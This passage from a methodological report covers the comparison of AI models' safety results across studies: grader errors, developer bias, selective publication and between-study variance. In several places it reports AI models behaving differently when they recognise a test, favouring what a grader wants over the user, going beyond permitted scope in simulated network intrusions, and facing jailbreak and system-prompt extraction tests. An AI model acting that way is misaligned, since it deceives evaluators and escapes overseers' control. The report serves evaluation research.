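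Combining several graders helps only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel agreed more closely with people, but apologies still affected its judgments. In Schwinn and colleagues' data, the graders were nearly unanimous about some requests and consistently wrong about them.

### Regrading saved responses

The best remedy is to run one grader over every saved response from both studies. This requires the full text of the prompts and responses for every model in the comparison. A developer that considers the responses too dangerous to release could run an agreed grader itself and publish the counts. In the invented example, regrading both tests with the imperfect grader would give 0.35, much closer to the true 0.29 than either mixed result. Regrading cannot remove shrinkage or errors that differ by model. When failures are rare, a grader with a very low false-positive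 rate is the better choice, even if it misses more failures.

If regrading everything is impossible, the analyst can regrade a random sample of each model's responses and estimate how much the new grader would change the rate. Suppose the old grader flagged 20% of B's responses. The new grader grades 50 of the flagged responses and 100 of the others, and labels 40 of the flagged ones and 2 of the others unsafe. The estimated rate under the new grader is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 17.6%, with a margin of error of about three points from the regrading alone. The sample has to include responses that the old grader passed. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged responses, which is enough to count StrongREJECT's false alarms but not the harmful responses it missed.

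The subsample needs to cover every model, because a shift measured on A may not apply to B. The check requires the sampled texts, the old verdicts, and the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses in the full study.

### Correcting rates with measured errors

When the responses are gone but someone has measured the grader's error rates, the analyst can solve the first formula for the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the result, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

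θ = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

The correction works only if TPR is greater than FPR. Suppose the HarmBench classifier flagged 30% of A's responses and 20% of B's on 400 prompts. With the rates from Gao's test (TPR 0.974, FPR 0.16), the corrected figure is (0.30 − 0.16)/(0.974 − 0.16) = 17% for A and (0.20 − 0.16)/0.814 = 5% for B. The log-odds gap grows from 0.54 to 1.39.

The corrected estimate is very uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that allows for sampling error in both the test and the human labels. For B, this interval runs from 0% to about 12%, even with 596 labels. In one of the paper's examples, a grader with rates of 90% and 30% needs about 200 human labels for an interval narrower than ten points, assuming an unlimited test set.

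Gao suggests a simpler correction for the classifier, multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For B this gives 0.20 × 0.835 = 17%, more than three times the other estimate. But precision depends on the share of responses that are unsafe. It was 0.835 in a set where 45% were unsafe, whereas only about a quarter of the classifier's flags would be correct for a model with a true rate of 5%. Lee and colleagues' method allows the unsafe share to differ between the labelled set and the test, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same.

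Those rates often differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the correction on exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

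Separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the same formula then gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A second method, PPI++, starts from each model's human-labelled average and adjusts it using the grader's marks on the remaining answers. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large a lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. However, an interval that includes zero doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. In mathematics the interval included zero and the models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind.

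These tests measured correctness, so their error rates may not carry over to safety. But the correction probably still needs human-labelled responses from each model being compared, and those labels may be faulty. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for suspicious answer keys in seven benchmarks, four of them built to test graders and similar models. Their method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items, and GPT-5.4 classified 81% of those as mislabelled or subjective.

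The correction is almost useless for the safest models. If a model's true unsafe rate is 0.1%, the analyst has to know the grader's false-positive rate to within a small fraction of that. But a grader that wrongly flags none of 3,000 safe responses could still, by the rule of three, have a false-positive rate as high as 0.1%. When failures are this rare, it is easier to have people check every flagged response and a sample of the rest for misses.

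### Including the grader as a covariate

The weakest remedy uses only published rates and adds a term for the grader to the statistical model. Dubois and colleagues build statistical models of this kind, with one term for the grader, one for the AI model that wrote the response, and an interaction term that lets a grader's scoring differ for particular AI models. In their examples, several graders score the same responses, so the terms can be estimated separately.

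In a typical safety network, each study has one grader, so adding a plain grader term doesn't change the comparison between models. Like a test's difficulty, the term becomes part of the study level and cancels. Only an interaction between grader and model can change the comparison. To estimate it, the analyst needs studies in which both graders marked the same pairs of models, and enough of them to separate the grader's effect from the scenario set's. If every HarmBench study used one grader and every AIR-Bench study used another, no amount of published data would separate the two effects.

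## Allowing for who built the model and who ran the test

Two studies can be hard to link because of who ran them, even if their scenarios match and they use the same grader. A developer that tests its own model knows how to run it well, may have trained it on similar scenarios, and decides whether to publish the result. These advantages usually help the developer's own models more than its rivals', so they change the measured gap between them rather than cancelling out as an equal advantage would.

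### How the evaluator can change the gap

Evaluators put more effort into models they know. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that differences in access, and each company's familiarity with its own models, made a fair comparison difficult. An evaluator that has worked with one model for months knows which instructions and tools suit it, and will probably run a rival on default settings. Familiarity can also put the evaluator's own model at a disadvantage. One of OpenAI's tests used prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well on them, which OpenAI said was to be expected.

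Developers can also use settings that outsiders can't. According to the Future of Life Institute's table from November 2025, Anthropic's biological tests used "helpful-only" variants, which are versions of a model without its usual refusals. Outsiders normally have to use the public service, with any filters the developer has added. Results from helpful-only variants and results from the public service belong to different nodes.

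A developer can train a model to do well on the developer's own test, even without meaning to, if staff use the scores to choose between training runs. A rival's model that was never trained for the test would then look worse by comparison on that test than on others. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

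Finally, developers choose what to publish. In the same November 2025 table, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had reported no tests of cyberattack skills, autonomous AI research or scheming. Meta and xAI had reported no tests of autonomous AI research. Readers can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or kept the result to itself. Some gaps are harmless. For example, Google left two tests out of a suite on AI research because they needed internet access, which has no bearing on how the model would have scored.

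Selective publication can bias a comparison even if every published number is correct. In the invented example with models A, B and C, B's true log odds of an unsafe response are 0.29 higher than C's. With 400 prompts, the estimated gap between B and A has a standard error of 0.21. Suppose B's developer ran five such tests and published only the one that made B look best. The best of five results is, on average, about 1.16 standard errors better than the mean, or 0.24 here. The estimated difference between B and C would therefore shrink, on average, from 0.29 to 0.05.

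### When the developers' advantages cancel

Let h be the amount by which a developer's own testing lowers its model's log odds of an unsafe response, relative to the other models in the study. If B's developer compared B with A, and C's developer compared C with A, the indirect estimate is

estimated B − C = true B − C − h(B) + h(C)

Suppose h is 0.5 for both developers and a third company built A. If both developers ran their own tests, the two advantages cancel and the estimate is the true 0.29. If B's developer ran its own test but an independent evaluator tested C, the estimate is −0.21, and B wrongly appears safer. With the roles reversed, the estimate is 0.79. So linking one in-house study to one independent study can be worse than linking two in-house studies, even though the independent study is better on its own.

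Who built the comparator also matters. If B's developer also built A, both models get the same advantage in that developer's study, and the advantage cancels out of the gap between them. C still gets its advantage in the other study, and the estimate is again 0.79. This is one reason to prefer an old model from a third company as the comparator.

The cancellation is unreliable, though, because h can differ between developers. It is negative for a developer that attacks its own models hardest and positive for one that trains against its own test, and the analyst rarely knows either value.

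### What medicine does about sponsors

Drug companies run many of the trials of their own drugs. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured what happens when they also control publication. Of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants registered with US regulators, 31% had never appeared in a journal. Judging by the journals, 94% of the trials had positive results, compared with 51% in the regulators' own analysis. The published effects were 32% larger than those in the regulators' files.

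For an indirect comparison, the variation between drugs matters more than that average. The exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. If two drugs both had a true standardised effect of 0.30, exaggeration by those amounts would raise their published effects to 0.33 and 0.51, and an indirect comparison through placebo would wrongly favour the second drug.

Ades and colleagues describe a way to adjust for this kind of bias. The analyst sorts the studies into two groups, low and high risk of bias. A low-risk study estimates the true difference δ. A high-risk study estimates δ + β, where β follows a normal distribution with mean b and variance σ². The analyst can take b and σ² from earlier research on many other meta-analyses, or estimate them from the network itself if it has enough studies. Researchers have used the second approach for sponsor bias, for optimism about new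 drugs, and for the tendency of small studies to show larger effects.

In an AI network, β would apply when exactly one of the two models belongs to the evaluator, and its sign would depend on which one. The mean b corrects the estimate, and σ² reduces the weight of in-house studies because nobody knows how biased each one is. If σ were 0.3, the variance of the B-against-A gap in the invented example would rise from 0.043 to 0.133, and that study would have about a third of its former weight.

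Estimating b is hard because it requires pairs of models that both a developer and an independent evaluator have tested, preferably on the same scenarios. If every developer uses its own scenario set, analysts can't separate the in-house effect from the effect of the scenarios. They also can't borrow a value from medicine, because a drug company can't train its drug to pass a trial the way a developer can train a model to pass a test. Until there are better data, analysts can repeat the analysis with several plausible values of b and report how the answer changes.

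### Whether the shape of the network causes bias

Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. Some medical statisticians argue that indirect comparisons are biased if researchers choose comparators based on how well the treatments work. Ades and colleagues agree that the choice is far from random, because companies usually test new products against placebo to win approval. But they argue that the structure of a network of comparisons cannot by itself bias the estimates, although it does determine how a bias in one part of the network spreads to the rest.

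They do accept that some manufacturers test a competitor's drug at a less effective dose to make their own look better, a practice known as comparator preference bias. Their remedy is to give each dose its own node.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. If a developer compares its new model only with its own weak model from two years ago, the gap is large but correct, and an analyst can use it in an indirect comparison. If the developer runs a rival with low reasoning effort and labels the result with the rival's product name, the gap is misleading until the analyst gives that setting its own node. This reasoning assumes that the developer chose its comparators before seeing the results. If it ran ten rivals and published only the three with the worst scores, it reported selectively, and splitting nodes would not fix that.

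### Tests of rivals' models

The August 2025 exercise is the clearest case of two developers testing each other's models. OpenAI ran its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic ran its own tests on OpenAI's models. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public interface, usually with reasoning turned on. It left out tests that relied on developer messages because the two companies structure these differently.

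In OpenAI's half, all six models could be run on the same scenarios and scored by the same graders, so the results could be compared directly. On a test of whether a model would reveal a password hidden in its instructions, o3 and both Claude models had perfect scores. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, OpenAI's reasoning models did best. The main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each.

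OpenAI then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. The grader tended to mark a response as a failure when the model redirected the request instead of bluntly refusing. For example, when a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria and a reminder of the law, and the grader counted this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. A common comparator can't remove this kind of error, and OpenAI found it only by reading the responses.

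The design could have measured the in-house effect if both companies had run the same scenarios. The gap here is the OpenAI model's log odds of an unsafe response minus the Claude model's. OpenAI's study would estimate the true gap minus OpenAI's in-house advantage, and Anthropic's would estimate the true gap plus Anthropic's in-house advantage. If the two advantages were equal and the results were −0.2 and 0.8, the true gap would be the average of the results, 0.3, and each advantage would be half the difference between them, 0.5. But each company used its own tests, and Anthropic's covered some unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". A disagreement between the two companies' results could have come from the scenarios as easily as from the evaluators. OpenAI cautioned against making sweeping claims.

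Government institutes have no model of their own to favour. In a joint test of OpenAI's o1 published in December 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes also tested o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lets an analyst compare models from two developers. However, the institutes measured skills in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, so their results can't show which model behaves more safely.

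A more recent British test did record unsafe behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put models from OpenAI and another developer into simulated computer networks and told them to break into three connected environments. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which a model went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved the other developer's models. We can't use these counts to rank the developers without knowing how many runs each developer's models made. If, for example, Sol made 20 runs and the other models made 170, the rate would be one event per ten runs for both.

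Among the system cards of 2026, the best cross-developer evidence is Gray Swan's prompt injection test, which appears in both Anthropic's card and OpenAI's. Because an outside company ran the test, the developers had much less influence over how it was run, but each still decided which results to print in its card. The scores also measure complete products, including their safeguards, rather than the models alone.

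### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If every model recognised a scenario set equally often and reacted in the same way, most of the effect would cancel out, much as a difference in difficulty would. The link fails when recognition depends on both the model and the scenario set.

Suppose three models all produce unsafe responses 20% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 2% of the time when they do. On the first scenario set, A and B each recognise 10% of the scenarios, so both have an observed rate of 18.2%. On the second set, A still recognises 10%, but C recognises 70%, so C's observed rate is 7.4%. The indirect estimate of B minus C is 1.02 in log odds, so B's estimated odds of an unsafe response are almost three times C's, even though the models would be equally safe in ordinary use. Because A's score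 is the same on both sets, checking the common comparator would not reveal the error.

Recognition does vary in this way. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats, which is another reason not to link a chat test to an agent test. But the researchers asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, and a model that can answer correctly may not consider the question unprompted.

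More recent work suggests the problem is more serious. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint research with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being tested or overseen affected their behaviour. The two organisations also found that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Two versions of one model might therefore treat a test differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main limits of testing only a finished model.

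Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by making the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a filter for realism, according to the Future of Life Institute's table. For linking, the evaluator should also report how often each model mentioned being tested, separately for each scenario set. A large difference between models is a good reason to refuse the link, but a small difference is weaker evidence in its favour because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

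### What outside assessors can see

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their publications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

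The redactions can be extensive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal. The terms were stricter for the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed an internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, yet it redacted nothing. That review relied on a single document, so there was less to remove.

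OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce, a nonprofit, gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning and run some of its own evaluations, but it can't publish results for internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

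Among the other assessors, Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for models' attempts to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will first examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

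This access could help with selective reporting. Turner and colleagues could measure the missing antidepressant trials only because a regulator held records of them all. An assessor inside a developer could keep a similar record of every safety test the developer ran, then publish how many never appeared in a system card. Transluce's terms already let it examine many transcripts from earlier evaluations.

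### What the assessors would have to run in common

None of these arrangements yet produces a comparison between developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests matter more than access for an indirect comparison, because a detailed study of one developer's models doesn't link them to any other developer's.

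METR is the obvious organisation to supply the link, since it has agreements with both companies. It would need to run the same scenario set at both companies, with the same grader, number of attempts and level of reasoning effort. It should keep the scenarios private so neither developer can train on them. Transluce could do the same with its own evaluations if it gained similar access to a second developer.

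The assessors should also run at least one shared model at every site. An open-weight model is best, because anyone can keep an exact copy and its developer can't change it. If the scenarios and grader are identical, the shared model is mainly a check on the equipment and settings. With 1,000 prompts at each company, chance would seldom move a failure rate near 50% by more than about four percentage points. If the shared model failed 50% of the time at one company and 40% at the other, the set-ups would have to differ in some way, and the analyst should find out how before comparing anything else.

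The companies would have to agree beforehand to let the assessors publish the number of failures and attempts for each released model and type of harm, whatever the results. An indirect comparison needs these counts, and they would reveal much less about how a model works than the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

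## Modelling how much results vary between studies

The gap between the same two models will rarely be identical in two studies, even when the studies match on every feature the analyst has checked. The intervals calculated so far for indirect comparisons account only for the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts. A random-effects model also accounts for variation between studies, which is often larger and which extra prompts can't reduce.

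### The random-effects model

Suppose several studies tested both A and B. Each study i has a true gap δᵢ, the log-odds difference it would find with unlimited prompts. The random-effects model assumes that the true gaps follow a normal distribution, and that each observed gap differs from its true gap by sampling error:

δᵢ ~ Normal(d, τ²)

observed gapᵢ ~ Normal(δᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here d is the average gap, Vᵢ is the sampling variance, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true gaps. If tau is zero, every study has the same true gap and the earlier formulas apply unchanged.

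About 95% of true gaps lie within 1.96τ of the average. On the log-odds scale, this means that the odds ratio is within a factor of e^(1.96τ) of its median. Ades and colleagues give the example of magnesium as a treatment after a heart attack. A 1993 meta-analysis found it effective, so the negative result of a very large later trial, ISIS-4, surprised researchers. But τ in the earlier trials was 0.58, which gives a factor of about 3.1, so the effect in a single trial could easily have been three times the median or a third of it. The ISIS-4 result was within the range that the earlier trials implied, but nobody had remarked on how wide that range was. With the same τ, if B's odds of an unsafe response were typically half of C's, they could be a sixth of C's in some studies and one and a half times C's in others.

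A study of several models needs one more assumption. If A is the baseline, the B-to-A and C-to-A gaps both depend on how A did in that study, so they are correlated. When tau is the same for every pair of models, the correlation must be ½. The B-to-C gap is the difference between the other two, so its variance is τ² + τ² − 2ρτ², which equals τ² only if ρ = ½. The same assumption can be written as an extra term in the additive model:

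logit(p) = study level + model effect + u

The term u takes a separate random value for each AI model in each study and has variance τ²/2. The gap between two models includes two of these values, so its variance is τ².

Most analysts use one tau for the whole network. The reasons Chaimani and colleagues give are that it lets analysts use information from the rest of the network for comparisons with only one or two trials, makes the estimate of tau more precise, and simplifies the calculation. The disadvantage is that a comparison whose own trials have consistent results gets a wider interval because results elsewhere in the network are inconsistent. For AI models, the gap between two versions from one developer probably varies less between studies than the gap between models from rival developers, so a single tau may be too large for the first comparison and too small for the second.

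In an indirect comparison with one study on each side of the common comparator, each study adds τ² to the variance, which becomes V(BA) + V(CA) + 2τ². In the invented example with models A, B and C, the estimate was 0.29 with an interval of −0.22 to 0.79. A τ of 0.55 widens the interval to −1.32 to 1.89. Even with unlimited prompts, the margin would be 1.52 on either side.

### Separating scenario sets, graders and evaluators

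For safety results, it would help to know where the variation comes from. The random term u can be split into parts:

u = u(scenario set) + u(grader) + u(evaluator) + remainder

Each part has its own variance and describes how one ingredient of a study favours or disadvantages a particular model. The parts exclude effects that are equally harsh on every model, because those cancel when models are compared.

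If every evaluator uses its own scenario set and its own grader, the data depend only on the sum of the variances for scenario sets, graders and evaluators. Variances of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, in that order, would fit any table of results exactly as well as 0.01, 0.12 and 0.02. The practical advice would be very different, though, because regrading saved responses with one grader would remove most of the variation in the second case but hardly help in the first.

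To separate the sources of variation between studies, evaluators have to combine them in different ways. The grader's contribution is the easiest to estimate because it only requires regrading existing responses, whereas a useful estimate of the evaluator's contribution would require several organisations to run the same scenarios.

Existing variance studies mostly measure variation within a single evaluation rather than between studies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI graders mark 141 responses from four models to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the graders' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Another 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular responses, and less than 0.5% came from the wording of the grading prompt.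 In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in leniency account for more than 94% of the variance of average scores on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that collecting more items reduces the error from the choice of items but not from the choice of grader.

Messing's 16.7% is the more relevant figure for comparing models, as it would include any tendency of a grader to be harsher on one model's responses. Messing didn't separate that tendency from ordinary disagreement about borderline cases.

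Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, come closer to measuring the variation that matters. In their tests, an AI "auditor" plays the user over several turns, and another AI model grades the conversation. They varied the tested model, the auditor and the grader. The tested model explained 0.52 of the variance in scores, the auditor 0.28 and the grader 0.25 (shares on this measure don't add up to one). They argue that most of the grader's share cancels in comparisons between models but the auditor's doesn't, because different auditors expose different weaknesses, though they didn't measure how much cancels. The tested model's share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary competing models, because the tested models included versions with their refusals deliberately removed. Gautam and colleagues used only one set of eight scenarios, and say that estimating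 the variation between sets would have taken many more sets and far more computing than they had available.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the effects of scenario sets and graders are hard to separate. Among their tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks ranked the models more similarly if both used an AI grader. After they accounted for this, benchmarks on the same subject no longer ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks on different subjects. But refusal tests usually need an AI grader and reasoning tests usually have an answer key, so subject and grading method are hard to tell apart even in a data set this large.

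Large leaderboards have the same difficulty. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers capabilities. A model's contributor explained about 9% of the variance, more than its architecture did. Even with that many models, few combinations of contributor, architecture and other features occurred, so Hardy and colleagues treat the estimates for specific combinations as merely descriptive.

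An analyst also has to decide whether the results should apply to other graders. Messing treats test items as a random sample from a larger pool but the grader as fixed, because researchers usually pick a grader on purpose. The interval for a claim that B is safer than C has to include variation between graders, unless the claim is limited to one named grader.

### Estimating tau from two studies

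The direct comparisons of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the earlier exercise show how little two studies reveal about tau. The gap was 1.45 on HarmBench and 0.39 on AIR-Bench, with rough standard errors of 0.40 and 0.07. The two gaps differ by 1.06, and the expected square of that difference is 2τ² plus the two sampling variances. This gives

τ² = (1.06² − 0.40² − 0.07²)/2 = 0.48

so tau is about 0.7, somewhat larger than in the magnesium trials.

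A 95% confidence interval for this tau, calculated with the Q-profile method, runs from 0.17 to 24. The lower end would mean that the two tests nearly agree apart from sampling error, and the upper end is implausibly large. According to Cochrane's handbook, such intervals are likely to be informative only with about five or more studies.

The average gap is also uncertain, with a random-effects estimate of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.52. Assuming that tau is zero would reduce the estimate to 0.42, because AIR-Bench has far more prompts and would get 97% of the weight. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that made this assumption and found potentially moderate or large variation between studies in 26 of them. Cochrane advises against using a statistical test for heterogeneity to choose between this assumption and a random-effects model.

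The practical question is usually what gap to expect on a new test. For k studies, Cochrane gives a 95% prediction interval of

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where M is the average gap, SE is its standard error, and t comes from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two studies t is 12.71, so the interval runs from −10.2 to 11.9. At one end, Claude's odds of a safe response would be about 27,000 times GPT-5's, and at the other GPT-5's would be over 140,000 times Claude's. Replacing 12.71 with the usual 1.96 gives a more plausible −0.86 to 2.55, but only by treating the estimate of tau as exact. Cochrane encourages prediction intervals only when there are about five or more studies.

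With enough studies, a prediction interval shows how much the gap is likely to vary between similar tests, which the confidence interval for the average doesn't show. Suppose ten very large studies had an average gap of 0.8 in GPT-5's favour and a tau of 0.55. The confidence interval for the average would run from 0.41 to 1.19, so GPT-5 would clearly be safer on average. But the prediction interval would run from −0.5 to 2.1, and Claude would be safer on about 7% of similar tests.

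### Borrowing tau from elsewhere

The rest of the network is one source of outside information. Six models were tested on both HarmBench and AIR-Bench, and with a common tau, all six contribute to its estimate, which is about 0.55 with a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 1.5. This interval is much narrower than 0.17 to 24, but the estimate still depends on how two particular tests differ, and a third test might differ from them much more.

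Borrowing can also mislead. In the earlier exercise, the analyst could see both scores for only four comparators, which give a tau of 0.16. Tau is this small because one of the two models with a hidden score was GPT-5, whose shift between the tests differed most from the others'. Adding that tau to the indirect estimate through Gemini would widen its interval to −0.91 to 0.35, which still excludes both direct results. Tau measured on older or weaker comparators may therefore be too small for the leading models.

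A Bayesian analysis includes outside information through a prior, which is a probability distribution for tau chosen before looking at the results. With only two studies, the prior largely determines the answer. The table shows a simplified version in which the analyst assumes an exact value of tau for GPT-5 and Claude.

| Assumed tau | Average gap | 95% range for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | −0.10 to 1.46 |
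| 0.55 | 0.81 | −0.56 to 2.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | −1.55 to 3.31 |

All three ranges include zero, so none of these assumptions justifies a confident prediction that GPT-5 will be safer on the next test. GPT-5 was still safer on both tests that the two models took.

Medical statisticians can base a prior on past research. Ades and colleagues report that analyses of many thousands of meta-analyses found a median tau of about 0.3 on the standard normal scale, or roughly 0.54 in log odds. This is nearly equal to the estimate from the six AI models, but only by coincidence. AI safety has no comparable collection of studies. Desai and colleagues released each model's score on each item, which could start one. An analyst could use these scores to calculate how much the gap between each pair of models changes across similar safety benchmarks. Because one team ran every test, the resulting tau would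 leave out variation between evaluators and would probably be too small for published results from different organisations.

The prior on tau should also allow for larger values for safety than for capabilities. Desai and colleagues predicted responses to pairs of benchmarks, first with one underlying trait and then with a separate trait for each benchmark. Using separate traits improved the predictions by only 0.012 for pairs on the same capability, compared with 0.032 for pairs on the same safety subject, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

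### Explaining the variation with meta-regression

Instead of only measuring the variation, an analyst can try to explain it. Meta-regression adds a feature of the study, x, to the model:

δᵢ ~ Normal(d + βxᵢ, τ²)

For example, x could be the share of requests embedded in a longer text, and β would measure how much the gap between two models changes as that share rises. If x explains much of the variation, the remaining tau shrinks.

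This needs many studies. Ades and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of ten, yet three quarters of nearly 15,000 Cochrane reviews had meta-analyses with seven or fewer studies. With two studies, a straight line fits both points exactly, whatever x is. HarmBench has copyright requests and AIR-Bench has many more prompts, and either difference would perfectly "explain" the change in the gap from 1.45 to 0.39. Trying many features on slightly more studies is similarly unreliable because some will fit by chance.

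Results for each prompt are a better source. In medicine, multilevel network meta-regression combines data on individual patients from some trials with summary data from others. Ades and colleagues report that, in limited experience so far, it has reduced heterogeneity and inconsistency. The same method can treat prompts as it treats patients. Within one study, an analyst can compare the gap between two models on direct requests with the gap on embedded requests, using the same grader and settings. A few hundred prompts may be enough for that, whereas ordinary meta-regression would need at least ten studies. But estimating the effects of features that are constant within a study, such as the evaluator, still requires many studies.

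### The error from an unnoticed effect modifier

With few studies, an effect modifier can cause a large error even if it isn't more common on one side of the network than the other. Ades and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which trials are infinitely large and a treatment's effect is 1 normally but 2 when some unnoticed feature is present, as it is in half of all trials. The average effect is 1.5. The method is unbiased for any number of trials, because overestimates and underestimates balance in the long run, but an estimate from one trial is always wrong by 0.5. With two trials, the expected absolute error is 0.25, because half the time the trials differ and their average is exactly right, and half the time they agree and are both wrong by 0.5. With ten trials, it is 0.12.

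Indirect comparisons usually have larger errors than direct ones. Suppose the feature changes the effects of B and C against placebo by the same amount. A direct trial of B against C would then have no error from this source, but an indirect comparison through placebo would have an expected error of 0.375 with two trials on each side, and about 0.18 with ten. An AI equivalent would be an attack that works on an old comparator but on neither of the two new models. Including the attack in a study changes both models' leads over the comparator, but not the gap between them.

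Even in medicine, it is normal to have few trials per comparison. Ades and colleagues cite a review of 201 networks in which the median was 1.3 studies per direct comparison, and 92% of the networks had at least one comparison based on a single study. For AI models, using several moderate-sized scenario sets from different sources would reduce the error that comes from having few studies, but doubling the number of prompts in one set would not.

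### Whose scenarios the average describes

A random-effects average describes a population of studies. Critics could object that, for AI safety, this population is whatever benchmarks researchers happened to publish. Researchers publish more on popular subjects and on harms that are easy to grade.

The objection is well founded. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) studied 148 developer-reported benchmarks, mostly of capabilities. Listing existing benchmarks several times, which added no new information, moved models by an average of 1.95 places in an equally weighted ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut this to 0.63. However, the two weightings predicted held-out results about equally well, so predictive accuracy does little to show which weights are right.

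A benchmark's label is not a reliable guide to what the benchmark adds to the average either. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on BBQ, the social bias test in HELM Safety, resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. An average that includes BBQ accuracy may therefore measure reasoning ability as well as safety. Many pairs of benchmarks labelled as refusal tests had correlations near or below zero.

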